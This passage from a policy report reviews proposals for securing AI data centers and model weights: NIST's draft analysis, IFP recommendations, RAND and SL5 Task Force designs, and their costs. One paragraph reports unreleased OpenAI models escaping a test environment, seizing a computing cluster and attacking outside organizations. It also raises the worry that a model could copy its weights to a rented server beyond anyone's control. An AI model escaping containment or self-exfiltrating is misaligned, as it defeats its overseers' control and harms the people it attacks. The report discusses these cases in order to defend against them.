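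The Action Plan's call for new standards led to a first technical document in July 2026, when NIST published the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239). Guo and Tomlinson, of NIST and CAISI, cite the Action Plan as background. The draft aims to identify where an AI data center needs different protection from a scientific supercomputer, for which NIST already has security guidance. It does not yet set a standard.

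Guo and Tomlinson start by dividing both kinds of system into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, and the storage zone holds the data and models. Users and outside data come in through the access zone, while administrators run everything from the management zone. They then compare the hardware, software and work done in each zone, list the threats that follow from the differences, and suggest defenses.

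In the access zone, for example, a supercomputer serves a limited group of researchers, while an AI data center may answer requests from the public and exchange data with outside systems all day. This gives attackers more ways in and staff more traffic to monitor. Hardware also fails daily or even hourly at the largest sites, which makes unusual activity harder to spot in real time.

Some of the other threats are less obvious:

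- Each server has a small processor that lets administrators control it remotely, even when its main operating system is off. An attacker who takes over this processor can change how the server starts up, and may keep access after the staff wipe the disks.
- When several customers share a data center, the customers, the model's owner and the operator all need protection from one another. If nobody clears a chip's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left behind.
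- AI agents that work inside a company's systems can act as insiders, just like employees.
- Attackers can tamper with the software that developers download. In December 2022 someone attacked PyTorch, a widely used tool for training models, through a malicious software package.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They would add confidential computing and a tamper-resistant component in each machine that verifies software before it runs. They also recommend that people approve critical actions, such as deploying a new model. They note that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, a defense on which RAND's experts disagreed.

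Most of these measures appear in RAND's 2024 report, which also connects them to classes of attackers. Guo and Tomlinson don't specify how strong each measure should be or which attackers it should stop. They consider it very important to sort data and model weights by how much protection they need, but leave that to later guidelines.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel to a related project. IFP wanted federal help in several of these areas. The comparison with supercomputers is useful, but it isn't the review of hardware security standards that IFP had requested from NIST.

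NIST released the document as an initial public draft and took comments until September 25, 2026. Even a final version would be voluntary for private companies. NIST guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so the military and intelligence sites that the Action Plan called for protecting wouldn't automatically have to follow the document.

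### How IFP's requests fared

IFP addressed its main requests to the executive branch, so the table below covers executive action but not legislation. A match between a proposal and a decision doesn't show that IFP caused the decision, because none of the official texts described above credits IFP.

| IFP's request | What the executive branch did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offer federal land for AI data centers | Biden ordered it, Trump continued it, and the Energy Department invited proposals for four sites | Adopted |
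| Speed up environmental review with categorical exclusions | Trump ordered agencies to use existing exclusions and create new ones | Adopted |
| Allow gas power alongside cleaner sources | Trump revoked the clean-power rule and made gas equipment eligible for help | Adopted |
| Use the Defense Production Act for energy equipment and loans | Trump invoked the act in April 2026, with no security terms reported | Partly adopted |
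| Appoint one official to lead the buildout | Trump's 2025 order divides the work among several departments | Not adopted in that order |
| Require strong security in return for federal help | Biden set initial conditions for federal sites; Trump revoked them and his order has no replacement | Not adopted after July 2025 |
| Improve security standards for AI data centers | The Action Plan recommends new standards, and NIST drafted an analysis of the computing environment | Partly adopted |
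| Help companies directly with screening, design and test attacks | The Action Plan recommends working with developers, without these specific services | Partly adopted |
| Build a pilot SL4 cluster | The Action Plan recommends standards and classified computing for government use, but no pilot | Not adopted in the plan |

The government adopted most of the proposals to speed up data center construction but far fewer of those to secure the data centers. This may be because faster permits please the companies and a president can order them at little expense, while strong security requires money, scarce experts and rules that companies might resist. The permitting reforms don't count as partial progress toward the exchange IFP proposed, because they leave the government with less to offer companies in return for security.

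### A European version

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed Special Compute Zones for Europe too. It wants the European Union to require most member states to set up at least one. *AI data centres in Europe*, its response to an EU consultation on cloud and AI policy, proposes that the zones start at 200 megawatts and that authorities be required to decide on permits within 180 days.

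CFG ties its security rules to RAND's levels, which IFP's 2025 plan didn't do. Ordinary commercial work would need roughly SL1 to SL2, and training large models would need SL2 to SL3. Only work critical to national or European security, such as defense and elections, would need SL3 to SL4. The tiers would make the requirements clearer and spare most companies the cost of the strictest measures. But a company training a leading model could comply with the rules at SL3, one level below the target in IFP's 2024 paper.

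## Proposals for security guidelines and a government-built secure data center, 2025 to 2026

While the government sped up permits without asking for security in return, IFP proposed that the government build a secure data center itself. It first made this proposal in March 2025, when it requested a pilot SL4 cluster. Sella Nevo, who had led RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, proposed a much larger version in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. IFP had put the paper online by mid-August 2025 as part of The Launch Sequence, a collection of project ideas on AI, science and security.

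### Nevo's plan for reaching SL5

Nevo wants the United States to be able to reach SL5 quickly, whether or not it ever decides to. It can't do so now. If national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from the most capable states, the country would still need years to get ready. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the preparation over two to three years, in five areas:

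- **Software:** The NSA and CISA would help companies audit their code. The defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- **Hardware:** The government would share some of its own anti-tamper technology with industry and fund research on chips that resist physical attack. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain from the factory to the data center.
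- **Personnel:** CISA would design a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems. This might require changes to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent.
- **Facilities:** The Departments of Defense and Energy would build secure data centers, starting with small ones.
- **Operations:** The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and the passwords of real employees. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats.

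The first step would be a feasibility study, which would also check whether existing sites can be converted. Small pilot facilities would follow. They would run finished models without training new ones, serve government clients, and house models in an emergency if they turn out to need protection after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would come last. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

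Nevo expects the full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no budget for the pilots or the other four areas, and no date for any step. Nevo says the agencies would need two to three years to coordinate their work, but doesn't promise that a full-scale site would open by 2028.

This plan requires less from the companies than the Special Compute Zones did, because the government can build a pilot without any developer's agreement. But using the data center as an emergency shelter may come too late to protect a model. By the time anyone learns that the model is dangerous or unusually valuable, its weights have spent months in the less secure cluster that trained it, where a thief may have copied them.

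### The August 2026 recommendations

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, published on August 6, 2026, made a government cluster part of a wider program. Tim Fist and Saif Khan led the work. They were responding to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the blog Noahpinion, presented the same proposals.

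Recommendation 19 proposes that CAISI and the NSA write guidelines to help companies protect model weights, particularly at SL4 or SL5, in line with the 2025 AI Action Plan. It also proposes that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centers such as RAND build a prototype SL4 or SL5 cluster for sensitive government work. Companies could move their most sensitive weights there "if the situation demands it". A pilot could use chips donated by American companies and would run only finished models. IFP refers readers to Nevo's essay for how to scale it up.

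The case for securing data centers rests on the US lead in AI. The Institute for Progress puts American models about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, citing CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thinks better policy could extend the lead to more than two years. Tighter export controls would add several months, and a crackdown on distillation would add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. A thief who copies the weights of the best American model could erase both the current lead and these gains at once. If that model can do AI research by itself, the thief could also use it to train the next one.

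That last step depends on chips as well as weights. IFP estimates that US companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and stealing weights wouldn't change that. China would have an equally good model but could run fewer copies of it and fewer experiments with it. Theft would therefore erase the US lead in models for a while, but US companies would keep the computing advantage that produced it.

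The cluster is also meant to keep AI models from escaping, a purpose that IFP's earlier plans didn't mention. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company HuggingFace. OpenAI could shut the models down because they were still on its own servers. IFP worries that a future model might copy its weights to a rented server, where nobody could reliably stop it. Isolation and limits on outgoing data would hinder such a model much as they hinder a spy.

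IFP wants this cluster to be separate from the one it proposes in Recommendation 10, where outsiders could verify what the chips are doing. Some verification equipment gives attackers and insiders more ways to breach security, so one building can't fully serve both purposes.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, wrote that the 23 recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options as powerful AI systems arrive. He was commenting on the whole package, so his view is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hand over its weights.

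### Counterintelligence and algorithmic secrets

A secure cluster does little to protect algorithmic secrets, but Recommendation 5 would do more. Fist and colleagues want the FBI, NSA and CIA to track foreign espionage against AI companies and to strengthen the companies' own counterintelligence. The agencies would help the companies monitor software use, compartmentalize sensitive information and watch their premises. The agencies would also run operations to track and mislead spies, including AI agents sent to steal research. The White House would order this in a classified memorandum.

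RAND's 2026 work on algorithmic secrets identified 44 ways to steal them and defined five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker as for weights. Most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels. Stopping a highly capable state could require isolated facilities and years of preparation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organization decide which ideas are worth that effort, and IFP doesn't choose a level either.

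The security proposals are also in some tension with IFP's first recommendation, which asks companies to publish more about the science behind AI progress, such as how performance improves with more computing power. Fist and colleagues answer that most leading companies in both countries probably know these general facts already, and they would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs. This is reasonable, but companies would have to decide which findings to share as science and which to keep secret, sometimes within a single paper.

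### Whether companies can stop a state today

IFP states flatly that AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced states from taking their weights. The evidence is fairly good, though little of it comes from the companies' public statements. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, a practice she expected to fade. Nevo reviewed companies' commitments and found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both observations date from 2025, and companies may do more than they promise.

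The best evidence for 2026 is the work of the companies' security staff, which suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached SL5. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief appear among the contributors to a draft standard meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic has also published research on confidential computing with the security company Irregular, which calls the technique a promising part of a system for protecting weights. IFP notes that no commercial AI data center is close to SL5.

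This evidence supports IFP's claim as it applies to top-priority operations, which SL5 is meant to stop. It is less clear how well the best-defended company would withstand an ordinary state operation, the kind SL4 is meant to stop, because only the companies and perhaps the government have the test results.

### RAND's design for a secure data center

IFP writes that RAND has already developed guidelines for SL4 and SL5 data centers. The newest, published two days before IFP's report, describes an SL5 site used only to run finished models.

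RAND proposes dividing the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. A service that answers questions needs traffic both ways, so a single diode can't seal it off. But if questions and answers travel through separate one-way channels, an intruder who breaks into the incoming channel can't use it to send anything out. RAND also wants mathematical proof that the rules for passing data between parts work as designed, and wants builders to leave out every feature the site doesn't need.

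In the March 2026 presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young designed a secure data center by starting from the losses they wanted to prevent, listing each step it had to perform, and cutting as many steps as they could. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what can enter the building. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, bringing the companies' existing buildings up to SL5 would be hard.

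RAND's designers have high confidence that their site could protect weights for five years, using computing hardware already on the market and without fundamental research breakthroughs. Five years is far longer than an eight-month lead requires. But this confidence rests on a design, and RAND still recommends detailed engineering and a prototype. RAND also acknowledges that the restrictions make the site unsuitable for most uses, and suggests it for national security, emergency response and pilots.

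### What the cost estimates cover

IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. It doesn't say how many chips either would hold or whether the estimates include the chips.

If it does, IFP's 2025 figure of $45,000 per chip for building a data center gives a rough upper limit on the size. Even with nothing spent on security, $50 million would pay for about 1,100 chips and $345 million for about 7,700. The million-chip training cluster that IFP expects by 2030 would cost $45 billion at the same price, or 130 times as much as the larger RAND site.

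Even scaled up, the estimates would be a poor guide to the cost of securing such a cluster. RAND's site can keep its software fixed because a finished model does the same thing every day. In a training cluster, researchers constantly change the code and run experiments, and many of the restrictions that make RAND's site safe would stop this work. Nevo's figure of tens of billions for full-scale facilities is a better guide, although it doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data center.

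### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, has gone furthest on training. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It started in March 2025 and had about 40 members that May. By March 2026, about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators were working on the technical side. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

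Their first result is a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, the approach the Foundation for American Innovation also recommends. The draft covers the measures companies have to plan years ahead, such as special buildings and chips.

A company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that handle the weights. Code could run there only after staff had tested and signed it, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would prevent anyone from copying the weights out even if every other defense failed. Buildings would follow much of the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding to stop radio signals from leaking out. Data sent between sites would pass through two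 encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

The bandwidth limit makes it hard to train a model across several facilities. Each enclave has to stay in one facility, and facilities training a model together keep exchanging corrections to its weights. A full set of corrections contains one number for every weight, so a link slow enough to stop a thief would also hold up these exchanges. The draft therefore requires people to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across distant sites may then be infeasible, though they speculate that sites could train by exchanging updates by drive once a day. The limit would be a serious obstacle for any of IFP's five-gigawatt clusters that spanned several sites.

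Today's chips also have security gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so they can't protect a model on their own if that processor is compromised. Commercial makers don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to combine permitted operations into a forbidden one that leaks data. The draft urges companies to approach chip makers early because new security features take years to develop.

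### Whether SL5 is feasible

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, cites estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by the most capable states needs another 18 months to four years of development. Counting from that month, the hardware would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030, so it could miss the Task Force's target. The agenda also notes that FIPS 140-3, one of the seven standards in IFP's 2025 plan, wasn't written with such attackers in mind. RAND's claim that a site needs no research breakthroughs may still be true, because RAND's design keeps people and networks away from the chips instead of relying only on the chips to resist tampering.

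Companies are most likely to object to the effect on research, and Thiergart raised this objection herself in 2025. She said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens. She also said that top engineers wouldn't move to a data center in the desert.

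The Task Force's draft addresses some of this. Companies would vet their own staff at five levels instead of waiting for government clearances. An office in San Francisco could join the secure network if it met the building rules, and research that doesn't need direct access to the weights could continue outside the enclaves. But every access point lies in a zone containing the network's terminals, and anyone entering such a zone unescorted would need the highest level of vetting and a second person present. A company would therefore have to put a large share of its researchers through the strictest checks or provide escorts for them.

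Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting would be good enough even then, or whether the government would have to take part. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, or secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

Nevo responds to the worry about delay by arguing that developing the tools doesn't slow AI down, since companies would bear the full burden only if the country decided to use them. This is a good argument for funding research and pilots, but a weaker one for buildings and chips. The Task Force says companies can't add those at short notice, so they would have to pay for much of SL5 before knowing whether they need it. A company that waits until its model is worth stealing could also spend six months of its roughly eight-month lead switching over.

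### New zones without the security exchange

In 2025, IFP proposed addressing the cost problem by giving companies faster access to power and permits in return for security. Thiergart suggested a similar exchange in May of that year, but hers would tie cheaper power to a specific security level.

In August 2026 IFP proposed zones again, but with different terms. Recommendation 21 asks Congress to create special industrial zones in places that volunteer. By August, local opposition had become a bigger obstacle to construction. In a Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area, and opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

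| | Special Compute Zones, 2025 | Opt-in industrial zones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The president, mainly under existing law | Congress, with approval from the state and local governments |
| What developers get | Faster permits, help with power, and loans | Faster permits |
| What developers owe | Security against theft and sabotage | Benefits for the host community, their own power supply and grid upgrades |
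| Role of security | A condition of federal help | One criterion when agencies choose sites |

Community benefits could include direct payments, guaranteed tax revenue, school funding or computing time for a local university. Agencies would assess a proposed site's security, energy supply and environmental suitability, but the developer would not have to protect its model weights. Under Recommendation 20, the government would provide Defense Production Act support for transformers and turbines, also without security terms.

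None of the 23 recommendations makes protecting weights a condition for power or permits. Under the 2026 proposals, a developer could accept a zone's faster permits and pay for the local school without following the SL4 guidelines. IFP doesn't withdraw the 2025 exchange, however, and Congress could write security conditions into a zone bill. Two of the proposals could also partly serve the same purpose. CAISI could sign contracts with AI companies to support their security work, and better verification technology might let rivals agree on security measures that are too expensive for any one of them alone. Both would take time, and companies could decline either one.
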